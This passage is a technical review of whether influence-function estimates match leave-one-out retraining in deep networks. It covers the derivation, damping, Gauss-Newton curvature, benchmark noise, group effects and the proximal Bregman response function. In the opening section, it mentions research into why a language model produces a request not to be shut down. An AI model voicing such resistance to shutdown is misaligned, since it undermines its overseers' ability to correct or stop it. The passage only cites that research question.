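# The validity of influence function estimates in deep neural networks

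## What an influence function estimates and what it assumes

An influence function estimates how a trained machine learning model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. It is one method of training data attribution, which scores training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour. The direct way to measure an example's contribution is leave-one-out retraining, in which the model is trained again without that example and the two models are compared. This requires a full training run per example, which is impractical for a large network. An influence function instead uses calculus to estimate the change from the existing model.

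Frank Hampel developed the influence function around 1970 in robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual observations can distort an estimate, and R. Dennis Cook introduced a related measure for regression in 1977. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought the idea to deep learning. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They wanted to know, for instance, whether a model produces a request not to be shut down by splicing together passages from its training data or by a more elaborate process. How far such findings can be trusted depends on what the formula computes, and its classical derivation covers much simpler models than these.

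### From an example's weight to a change in loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ, the numbers inside it, to make a loss small. L(z, θ) is the loss on one example z, which is high when the model predicts z badly, and J(θ) is the average loss over all N training examples. The gradient ∇J lists the slope of J along each parameter, and every slope is zero at a minimum. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a small move away from the minimum raises the average loss sharply.

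Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive the formula by taking weight away from z. They subtract a fraction ε of its loss from the objective:

J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0, this is the original training problem. At ε = 1/N, the contribution of z cancels and only the other examples remain. The weight on z varies smoothly between these two cases, so we can differentiate with respect to it. The response function θ(ε) gives the parameters that minimize this objective for each ε, and θ(0) is the trained model θ*.

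Since θ(ε) is a minimum for each ε, the gradient there is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

If H has an inverse at θ*, the implicit function theorem guarantees that this equation defines a single smooth curve θ(ε) near ε = 0. Differentiating both sides along that curve and setting ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε − ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so

dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This is the slope of the response function at the starting point. The influence estimate follows the straight line with that slope all the way out to ε = 1/N:

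θ without z ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient of L(z, θ) points towards parameters that fit z worse, which is the direction the model moves when z is removed from the training data. The inverse Hessian lengthens the step in directions where the training loss has low curvature and shortens it where the curvature is high.

Parameters are hard to interpret, so researchers usually ask about a query q: a test example, or for a language model a prompt and completion. The chain rule converts the parameter shift into a change in the query's loss:

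change in L(q) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive value means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z was helping. The rest of this report uses the sign convention for down-weighting z. Koh and Liang and Grosse and colleagues add weight instead, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula. Grosse and colleagues point out that a first-order approximation treats adding and removing symmetrically.

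The inverse-Hessian-vector product, the inverse curvature matrix multiplied by a gradient, is the hardest step to compute because the matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. Each query needs only one such product, and taking its dot product with each training example's gradient then requires little computation. For large language models, even that single product requires a compact approximation to the curvature, such as EK-FAC.

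### Four numbers

For example, fitting a single parameter θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with the loss ½(θ − x)² on each number x, gives their mean, θ = 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 changes θ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. Refitting without the 10 actually gives θ = 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

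In this case, the response function is exactly θ(ε) = (4 − 10ε)/(1 − ε). It starts at 4 with slope −6 and bends downward, reaching 2 at ε = ¼, where the straight line reaches 2.5. It bends because removing the 10 also removes its share of the loss's curvature, while the formula uses the curvature from before the removal. The same happens when any of the other numbers is removed.

| Number removed | Estimated θ | Retrained θ |
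|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 |

Every estimated shift is three quarters of the true one. For this problem with N numbers, the ratio is (N − 1)/N, so with a thousand numbers the estimate would be 99.9% of the true shift.

Estimating the change in a query's loss, rather than in θ, adds another linearization. Suppose the query is the number 2. At θ = 4, its loss is 2 and its gradient is 2, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the loss by ¼ × 2 × (−6) = −3. That would make the loss −1, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss falls to 0, a change of −2. The formula correctly predicts that the loss will fall, because the 10 was hurting the prediction of 2, but it overestimates the drop by 50%. This error also shrinks as N grows, because each removal moves θ less.

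### What the derivation needs, and how deep networks break it

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique optimum, that training reached it, that the loss curves upward in every direction there, and that the change to the training data is small enough for a linear approximation. Textbook statements replace most of these conditions with strict convexity, meaning a loss shaped like a single bowl, which is a stronger condition than the mathematics requires. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call it a misconception that the method applies only to convex losses. If a loss has many minima and each is strict, meaning that the loss rises in every direction away from it, the formula predicts how the minimum that training found will move.

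Influence functions assume a unique optimum, but deep networks often lack even strict minima. A model that depends on two parameters only through their sum shows why. If the loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − y)², every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = y is optimal. The Hessian is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. Its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its principal directions, are 2 for moving both parameters together and 0 for raising one while lowering the other equally. Because one eigenvalue is 0, the Hessian has no inverse and the influence formula is undefined. There is also no single parameter change to estimate, because when y changes, the whole line of optima moves, and the point that retraining reaches depends on where it starts.

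Real networks have many such directions. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions on the weights, symmetry alone gives networks with the common ReLU activation a number of exactly zero eigenvalues that grows with the square of the layer width, whatever the data. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) computed every eigenvalue in five small recurrent networks of 4,611 parameters each. The effective number of curved directions was about 23, and the remaining eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap separating flat directions from curved ones. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) found most eigenvalues near zero in a small GPT-type model trained on a Shakespeare task, where the largest was about 217.

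When some directions are exactly flat, Mlodozeniec and colleagues replace the inverse with a pseudoinverse, which inverts the curvature along the curved directions and is zero along the flat ones. Under their assumptions, the sensitivity computed by differentiating through a long training run converges to this version of the formula plus an unspecified component along the flat directions. The estimate can therefore be right about everything the data constrain without predicting where in the flat region a retrained model would end up.

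**The influence formula assumes that training reached the optimum.** Engineers stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. Suppose training on the four numbers had stopped at θ = 5. Retraining to the end without the 10 would then move θ by −3, but finishing the training would have moved it by −1 even with the 10 included. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum one can split a single optimization step in the same way, into a part that is identical for every training example and a part that depends on the example's weight. The influence formula measures only the second part. This is arguably an advantage for comparing examples, but the result no longer matches what retraining would produce.

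Influence functions assume positive curvature, but away from a minimum the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, meaning directions in which the loss curves downward. Inverting an eigenvalue of −0.1 turns a gradient component g in that direction into −10g, which is a large step the wrong way. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the Hessian's spectrum for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. The measurement used a public text collection, WikiText-2, rather than the model's training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed, so it is not quite the Hessian in the formula, and the paper treats its plot of the spectrum as only indicative. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a large language model is at a minimum of its loss.

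Influence functions assume that the change to the training data is small. For a single example, this seems the safest of the assumptions, because the example's weight, 1/N, is tiny when there are millions of training examples. The assumption is weaker for a group of examples, such as all documents on a subject. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of a small image classifier's training data. The linear approximation also assumes that the loss has smooth second derivatives, but the ReLU activation has a kink at zero.

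### Damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian

Damping, one of two repairs that are now standard, adds a positive number λ to every eigenvalue, replacing H by H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. In the two-parameter example, the eigenvalues 2 and 0 become 2 + λ and λ, so the matrix has an inverse. Damping multiplies a gradient component along a direction of curvature h by 1/(h + λ) instead of 1/h. With λ = 0.001, this factor barely changes for a direction of curvature 1, but it falls from a million to about 1,000 for a direction of curvature 0.000001. Real spectra show no gap between curved and flat directions, so no value of λ separates the two cleanly, and the person running the computation has to choose a value.

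Damping also changes what the influence function estimates. Bae and colleagues show that it amounts to adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the objective, which grows as the parameters move away from their current values θ*. In the four-number example, λ = 1 halves the predicted shift from −1.5 to −0.75.

Damping alone fails if some eigenvalue is more negative than −λ. The other repair deals with this by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian,

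G = average over the data of Jᵀ H_y J

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters (not the average loss J(θ)), and H_y is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The true Hessian has another term, which depends on the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. G omits this term, which amounts to treating the network as linear in its parameters around the current point. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, G has no negative eigenvalues.

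The true curvature and the Gauss-Newton curvature can differ even in a network with one parameter θ and output θ². With loss ½(θ² − y)², the true curvature is 6θ² − 2y and the Gauss-Newton curvature is 4θ². At θ = 0.5 and y = 1, the true curvature is −0.5 and the Gauss-Newton curvature is 1. The two are equal when the output fits y exactly, so that θ² = y.

With both repairs in place, and evaluated at the final parameters θˢ whether or not training converged, the estimate becomes

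θ without z ≈ θˢ + (1/N) (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes replacing the Hessian with G + λI as typical practice and says it tends to work well. The modified formula always gives a value, while the original does not always. But G + λI was chosen because it is invertible, which is not by itself a reason to expect the value to match retraining. Bae and colleagues found that the modified formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

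### Scoring the estimates

Researchers check an influence method by comparing its predictions with measured changes. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of predicted and measured values lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the values, so it measures how well the method orders the examples. Both range from −1 to 1. Neither measures whether the predictions are the right size. In the four-number table, both equal exactly 1 although every estimated shift is a quarter too small.

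Leave-one-out retraining requires a new model for every example tested, so much recent work uses the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and train a model on each. For each query, they add up the attribution method's scores for the examples in a subset to get its prediction for that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over many queries. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and trained several models on each with different random seeds, so one benchmark takes hundreds of training runs, which restricts it to small models.

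Adding up influence scores to estimate the effect of removing several examples assumes that their individual effects are additive. Park and colleagues note that influence functions imply this assumption, because a first-order approximation in the example weights is additive. The assumption fails when examples substitute for one another. If a training set contains the same fact twice, removing either copy may change nothing while removing both may change a great deal, so the individual effects would not sum to the joint effect.

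The score also doesn't measure whether predicted changes have the right magnitude, because it is based on rank correlation. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves a rank correlation unchanged. In the example of training on pairs drawn from the four numbers, the influence scores rank all six pairs correctly, so the rank correlation is perfect. But they predict a difference of 2.5 between the means of {1, 2} and {3, 10}, when the true difference is 5.

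Randomness in training lowers the score. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured the ratio of the variance in a model's output due to the random seed to the variance due to the choice of subset. The ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for a GPT-2 language model on WikiText-2. If one averages R retrained models per subset, the measured Pearson correlation equals the true one divided by √(1 + ratio/R). On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.39 with five seeds and 0.24 with one. Using few subsets introduces a separate bias in the Spearman version. After correcting for it, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of 96 subsets with 32.

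A low published score can reflect noise in the benchmark as much as a weakness in the method. Comparing methods on the same retrained models is more reliable than comparing scores across papers.

### Accuracy and target

An influence estimate can differ from the result of retraining because the computation is inaccurate, or because it accurately computes something other than the effect of retraining. Adding damping to the four-number example shows the difference. With λ = 1, the formula predicts that removing the 10 moves θ to 3.25. Exactly minimizing the damped objective, with the 10 removed and the penalty for moving θ still in place, gives 3.14. Ordinary retraining gives 2. The estimate is therefore off by 0.11 for the damped problem and by 1.25 for retraining. Of that 1.25, 1.14 is the difference between the exact solutions to the two problems, which a better algorithm for inverting matrices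 would not reduce.

Bae and colleagues use "error" for when the computation misses its target and "gap" for when the target itself differs from the result of retraining. Whether a gap matters depends on the use. A rough ranking may be enough to find mislabelled examples, but a claim that a model would behave differently without certain documents is a claim about retraining. Grosse and colleagues test how well their estimates match the PBRF, and explicitly leave open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand.

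## Tests against leave-one-out retraining

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct test of an influence estimate. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers ran this test on networks with a few dozen to 25 million parameters and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because the retraining was usually brief and noisy.

### Koh and Liang's tests on handwritten digits

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression, which has a convex loss and satisfies the assumptions of the derivation. They fitted it to 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked a misclassified test image and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. Then they retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted and measured changes in the test loss matched closely.

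Their second model was a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which they trained on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. It had not reached a minimum, since another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian also had non-positive eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 most influential images, they removed the image and continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps. This is warm-start retraining, whereas cold-start retraining restarts from the original initialization. The Pearson correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.86.

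A third experiment used the hinge loss of a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier. This loss is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, so it has a kink like the one in the ReLU activation. Influence estimates computed from it greatly overstated the effect of removing an example. When Koh and Liang kept the same trained model but replaced the kink with a smooth curve in the influence calculation, the estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the retraining results.

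These results made influence functions look usable well outside their classical setting. However, the evidence for deep learning came from one very small network, and the test covered only the training images that the formula had ranked highest. It would have missed any influential image that the formula scored near zero.

### Deeper and wider networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on progressively larger networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because it needs only a small network, whose Hessian can be inverted exactly. Any disagreement with retraining therefore could not come from an approximate inverse. They trained for 60,000 steps, removed an example and trained for 7,500 more. They examined the effect on the test flower with the highest loss, comparing influence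 estimates with retraining results for the top sixth of the training examples.

The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters during training, and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so the estimate used damping of 0.001, and the estimated parameter changes were far from the measured ones. Weight decay and damping both add a constant to the eigenvalues of the Hessian, but weight decay also restrains the retrained model because it is part of the training objective, while damping restrains only the estimate.

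The correlation was also lower in larger networks. It fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width of a network with one hidden layer rose from 8 to 50 units. It had also fallen considerably at a depth of eight layers, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian had risen. Stronger weight decay partly reversed these effects. In one comparison, raising its coefficient from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

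Basu and colleagues then tested Koh and Liang's small convolutional network. With weight decay, the estimates for the 100 top-ranked training images were mostly good, but the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. For 100 training images at the 30th percentile of influence, the correlations were much lower. Some of that drop would occur even if the formula were equally accurate for both sets, because the scores at the 30th percentile vary less and examples with nearly equal effects are harder to rank.

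For larger networks, they used the 40 top-ranked training images for each test image and retrained from the trained parameters for 6% of the original steps. The table gives Pearson correlations for the test image with the highest loss, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It lists the networks roughly from shallow to deep.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
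|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones, and that some networks need weight decay for the estimates to be accurate. The MNIST results with weight decay broadly fit this, although ResNet-18 scored higher than the two shallower VGG networks. On CIFAR-10, the same deep networks scored much higher than on MNIST, and three of them scored higher without weight decay. Basu and colleagues suggest that networks trained on CIFAR-10 have less spare capacity because the task is harder.

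With only forty images, small differences between correlations are unreliable. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.08 to 0.51 for a correlation of 0.24, and about 0.21 to 0.70 for a correlation of 0.49. The results are therefore precise enough to distinguish the small CNN from ResNet-50, but not to rank the deeper networks on MNIST. ResNet-18's higher correlation without weight decay on CIFAR-10 (0.72 against 0.64) could be due to chance, but LeNet's fall from 0.81 to 0.19 is far too large to explain that way.

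The choice of test image mattered about as much as the choice of network. When the test image had median rather than high loss, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.28 for LeNet on MNIST and from 0.64 to 0.25 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, though it barely changed for VGG13 on CIFAR-10. Koh and Liang had also used a misclassified image. High-loss images may be easier because their gradients tend to be larger, so removing a training example has a more detectable effect. On CIFAR-100, the estimates for ResNet-18 were poor even for high-loss images, and the Pearson correlation over several test images together was 0.15.

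### Noise in the ImageNet test

The largest experiment used ResNet-50, with about 25.5 million parameters, and ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. Basu and colleagues picked two test photographs, of a kit fox and a gila monster, and found the 50 training images with the highest influence scores for each. They removed these one at a time and continued training for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training. All the correlations were below 0.15.

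They also continued training for two epochs without removing anything. The loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The drop must have been on the kit fox, whose loss started at 2.634, because the gila monster's loss started at only 0.081. The model was still changing, so the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million has to be distinguished from that change.

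Unfinished training distorts the correlation only if its effect on the loss differs between runs, for example because the images arrive in a different order. If the extra two epochs had lowered the loss by exactly 0.679 in every retrained model, the correlation would have been the same, because adding a constant to every measurement doesn't change it. Basu and colleagues saw high variability among their measured effects and questioned whether removing one image can give a reliable measurement at this scale. An accurate method could have scored just as badly, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence for or against influence functions.

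### What brief retraining measures

The smaller experiments also used warm-start retraining. Basu and colleagues defended this shortcut by reporting that warm-start and cold-start retraining gave similar parameters and similar correlations with the influence estimates. Bae and colleagues later found that the two methods can give very different results in neural networks, which is part of their argument that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining.

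Brief retraining also stops before the parameters have finished moving. Under plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001, 30,000 steps complete almost all of the movement along a direction of curvature 1, but only about 3% along a direction of curvature 0.001. An undamped influence function predicts the full movement along both directions, but damping of 0.01 cuts the prediction along the flatter one to about 9% of the full movement. A damped estimate can therefore agree with brief retraining partly because both leave out movement in flat directions, where full retraining might have moved the parameters much further. Koh and Liang used Adam, which rescales its steps, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

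Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the apparent failures might come from such procedures rather than from the influence functions. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found that neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. The largest eigenvalue still rose with network size, as Basu and colleagues had found, so higher curvature did not reliably mean worse estimates. Epifano and colleagues attributed the conflict to the lack of statistical tests in the earlier study.

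Their experiment differed from the earlier one, however, because they retrained only the last layer of each network and computed influence only for that layer's parameters. With the earlier layers fixed, fitting the last layer of a classifier is essentially logistic regression, which is convex however deep the network is, so it is less surprising that depth made little difference. On larger problems, their results agreed with those of Basu and colleagues. The correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST and fell sharply for LeNet and VGG13.

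Epifano and colleagues also criticised the use of Spearman correlation and the retraining procedure. The correlation was about 0.85 both for an Iris network whose predicted changes closely followed the measured ones, apart from their scale, and for an MNIST network whose predictions deviated widely. This is a reason to report the size of the errors as well. When they plotted the test loss after every epoch of retraining, it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They took the jumps as a sign that the model had left its original minimum, in which case the measured change includes a move that the formula is not meant to predict. A jump in the loss on a single test image suggests that the model left the minimum, but does not prove it.

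They concluded that the flawed tests provide no evidence that influence function explanations are inaccurate. But if the tests are unreliable, high correlations obtained with them are also weaker evidence of accuracy. Results for small networks are stronger evidence for or against accuracy because the measured effects are larger. Each example has a weight of about 1/150 in Iris, compared with about 1/60,000 in MNIST.

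### Removing groups of examples

Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from noise. Basu and colleagues suggested doing this for large models. Removing a group is also a harder test of the formula, because the linear approximation has to hold for a larger change to the training data.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared the summed influence scores of groups of training examples with the actual effects of removing each group and retraining. They used logistic regression on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They made the test hard by grouping examples that were likely to move the model in the same direction, such as those with similar features, similar gradients or high influence on the same test point.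 The summed scores ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted effects were often far from the actual ones and usually too small.

The same pattern appeared in the four-number example, where the formula did not account for the curvature lost with the removed data. If we remove any fraction α of the numbers, the formula predicts exactly 1 − α times the true shift in the mean, so it still ranks groups of equal size correctly. When Koh and colleagues recomputed the curvature without each group and took one optimization step, the result closely matched actual retraining on most of their datasets.

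In models with more parameters, the shortfall differs between groups and is large when few of the remaining examples constrain the parameters that the removed group constrained. Koh and colleagues constructed cases where the summed influence and the curvature-corrected estimate had opposite signs, and they could not explain why the estimates did so much better on real datasets than the theory guaranteed. They left neural networks as an open question. In preliminary results from Basu and colleagues, the correlations for group removal in ResNet-18 ranged from only 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

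*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that influence scores can fail to find the most influential group even in linear regression. The scores underestimate the effect of removing examples with high leverage, which is how far the model's prediction for a training example moves when that example's label moves by one unit. Removing an example with leverage h has 1/(1 − h) times the effect that the influence function predicts. An outlier with high leverage can therefore have the largest true effect without having the highest score.

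Duplicates make the error much worse. Suppose a dataset contains two identical examples, each with leverage 0.4 and an estimated influence of 1 on some prediction. Removing one changes the prediction by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, because the other copy still constrains the model. Removing both changes it by 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, whereas the sum of their influence scores is 2. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing either of two examples alone raises a prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing just one.

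One way to select an influential group is to remove the top-scoring example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this selected more influential groups than a single round of scoring in all their experiments, including one with a two-layer network on MNIST, where they averaged over five trained models. The method can still miss a cluster of duplicates, because none of them looks important while the others remain. It also requires repeated retraining or a further approximation to it, which uses much of the computation that influence functions were meant to save.

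### Adding interactions to the estimate

More recent work tries to correct the sum without retraining. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the usual estimate of the parameter shift but replace the straight-line estimate of the change in the query's loss with a quadratic one:

change in L(q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ δ + ½ δᵀ H_q δ

Here δ is the summed parameter shift for the group and H_q is the curvature of the query's loss. When the 10 was removed in the four-number example, δ was −1.5 and the linear formula predicted a change of −3 in the query's loss. The extra term adds ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, which brings the prediction to −1.875, close to the true −2. Because δ is a sum, the quadratic term contains a product for every pair of examples in the group. The product is positive when two examples shift the model in ways that affect the query similarly,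 as near-duplicates do.

Heo and colleagues tested summed influence on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. They grouped similar examples and retrained from scratch, which avoids the problems of a brief warm start. The Spearman correlation for summed influence ranged from high on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

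Some of that gain may come from the choice of query. Heo and colleagues predicted the average loss on held-out data, which resembles the quantity that training minimizes. Near a minimum, the gradient of this loss can be small, which makes the linear term small too. Hu and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where the query is the training loss itself, the gradient is zero at the optimum and every example scores zero. The correction might matter less for a query about a single test image with a large gradient.

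The interaction term also helped to choose training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and averaged the model's scores on seven tasks. The average was 57.3 when they chose the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.0 when they chose at random, and 66.9 when they included the interaction term. In smaller experiments on MNIST, the images with the highest individual scores came mostly from a few classes, so they were redundant. A score can therefore estimate the effect of a single example reasonably well and still be a poor guide to which examples to combine.

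Summing individual influence scores works better for random groups. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) removed random groups from the training data of logistic regression, a small MNIST network and ResNet-9, and the summed scores ranked the groups accurately. The summed scores were again less accurate in predicting the size of the effect, measured with R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions and, as they computed it, falls when predictions have the wrong scale. Using the curvature of the removed examples to rescale the sum improved R² on all three models and brought it to 0.891 for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed. Dividing each group into two clusters and rescaling each cluster separately raised this to 0.945. For ResNet-9 with 1% removed, adding the clustering step raised R² from 0.965 to 0.975.

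The rankings were accurate for random groups and the correlations were near zero for groups of similar examples, but the two experiments differed in more than how the groups were formed. Choi and colleagues did not retrain on the reduced data. They compared their predictions with the proximal Bregman response function, which the damped formula approximates. Their results show that summed scores rank random groups well when that function is the target, but do not establish that the same scores would predict the results of retraining.

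Choi and colleagues also found that errors tended to be larger for groups whose members varied more in their influence on the query. A total near zero can mean that no example in the group matters or that strong opposing effects cancel. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) reports both cancellation and amplification among texts used to pretrain language models, so these interactions are not confined to small classifiers. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* represents the interactions among training groups directly. Its method predicted the effects of joint removal with less error than the methods it was compared with.

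Redundancy also limits exact leave-one-out retraining, because a near-zero estimate can be correct for a text that has a second copy in the training set. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examined self-influence, a record's effect on the model's performance on that record, as a measure of memorization. Records with near-duplicates were on average five times more extractable from the model, but their self-influence understated this risk. A low score for a single text therefore doesn't rule out that the model learned its content from that text and others like it.

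## The proximal Bregman response function as the quantity being estimated

The retraining tests did not establish whether low correlations came from inaccurate estimates, noisy retraining or a mismatch between the quantities compared. To find the source, Bae and colleagues constructed a sequence of training problems that begins with full retraining and ends with the influence formula. Each problem differs from the previous one in a single respect, so the distance between their solutions measures how much that change contributes. Most of the disagreement arose because the influence formula estimates a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the result of retraining.

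### Three gaps and two errors

The sequence begins with cold-start retraining without the example z, followed by warm-start retraining without z from the existing parameters θˢ. The warm-start gap is the difference between the two results. It is zero when the loss has a single minimum, because both runs end there, but it may be nonzero when the loss has many minima.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and starts from (0, 0). The loss on example A is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)² and the loss on example B is ½(θ₁ − 2)². Training on both leads to (2, 0), which fits both exactly. Retraining on A alone from (0, 0), a cold start, raises the two parameters equally and stops at (1, 1). Removing B and continuing from (2, 0), a warm start, changes nothing because the model already fits A. The influence formula also predicts no change, because the gradient of B's loss is zero at (2, 0). Its estimate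 therefore matches warm-start retraining but not cold-start retraining.

The proximity gap is the difference between warm-start retraining with and without the penalty that damping adds for moving away from θˢ.

If the original training stopped early, warm-start retraining also includes the effect of further training. To isolate the effect of z, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with a term that θˢ already minimizes. The solution of this modified problem is the PBRF. The resulting difference between the PBRF and warm-start retraining with the damping penalty is the non-convergence gap.

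The linearization error is the difference between the PBRF and its linear approximation. The solver error comes from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Bae and colleagues computed this product with LiSSA, an algorithm that repeatedly multiplies a vector by the curvature of the loss on small batches of data. Stopping LiSSA early has a similar effect to adding more damping.

The linearization error shrinks as the change in z's weight gets smaller, and the solver error shrinks with more computation. The three gaps would remain even if both errors were zero, because they are differences between exact solutions to different problems.

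### The proximal Bregman objective

For each value of ε, the PBRF gives the parameters that minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for the training input xᵢ. The first term penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on z, which represents taking weight away from z. The third is the damping penalty. At ε = 0, only the two penalties remain. Both are zero at θˢ, so θˢ minimizes the objective even if the original training had not converged. As ε increases, the model's loss on z rises while its other predictions and its parameters change as little as possible.

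The penalty Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence. If ℓᵢ(y) is the loss on example i when the network outputs y, and yˢ is the present output, then

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

The Bregman divergence is the height of the loss curve at y above the tangent line drawn at yˢ. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so the divergence is never negative. Subtracting the tangent also removes the slope of the loss at yˢ, which would otherwise make the model continue training.

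For the squared error ½(y − t)², the divergence is ½(y − yˢ)². For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current and new predicted probabilities. Neither divergence depends on the target t or the correct label. Bae and colleagues describe this as training on the original inputs with the model's own predictions as the labels. The penalty therefore preserves the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

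### From the objective to the influence formula

At the minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero:

(1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ [∇ℓᵢ(yᵢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ)] − ε ∇L(z, θ) + λ(θ − θˢ) = 0

Here yᵢ is the output f(θ, xᵢ), and Jᵢ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. To find how the minimum moves, we differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε = 0. By the product rule, the derivative of the first term with respect to θ has two parts. One is the average of Jᵢᵀ Hᵢ Jᵢ, where Hᵢ is the curvature of ℓᵢ, and this average is the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. The other part multiplies the second derivatives of the network by the expression in square brackets, which is zero at θˢ. That leaves

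(G + λI) · dθ/dε − ∇L(z, θˢ) = 0

so

dθ/dε = (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

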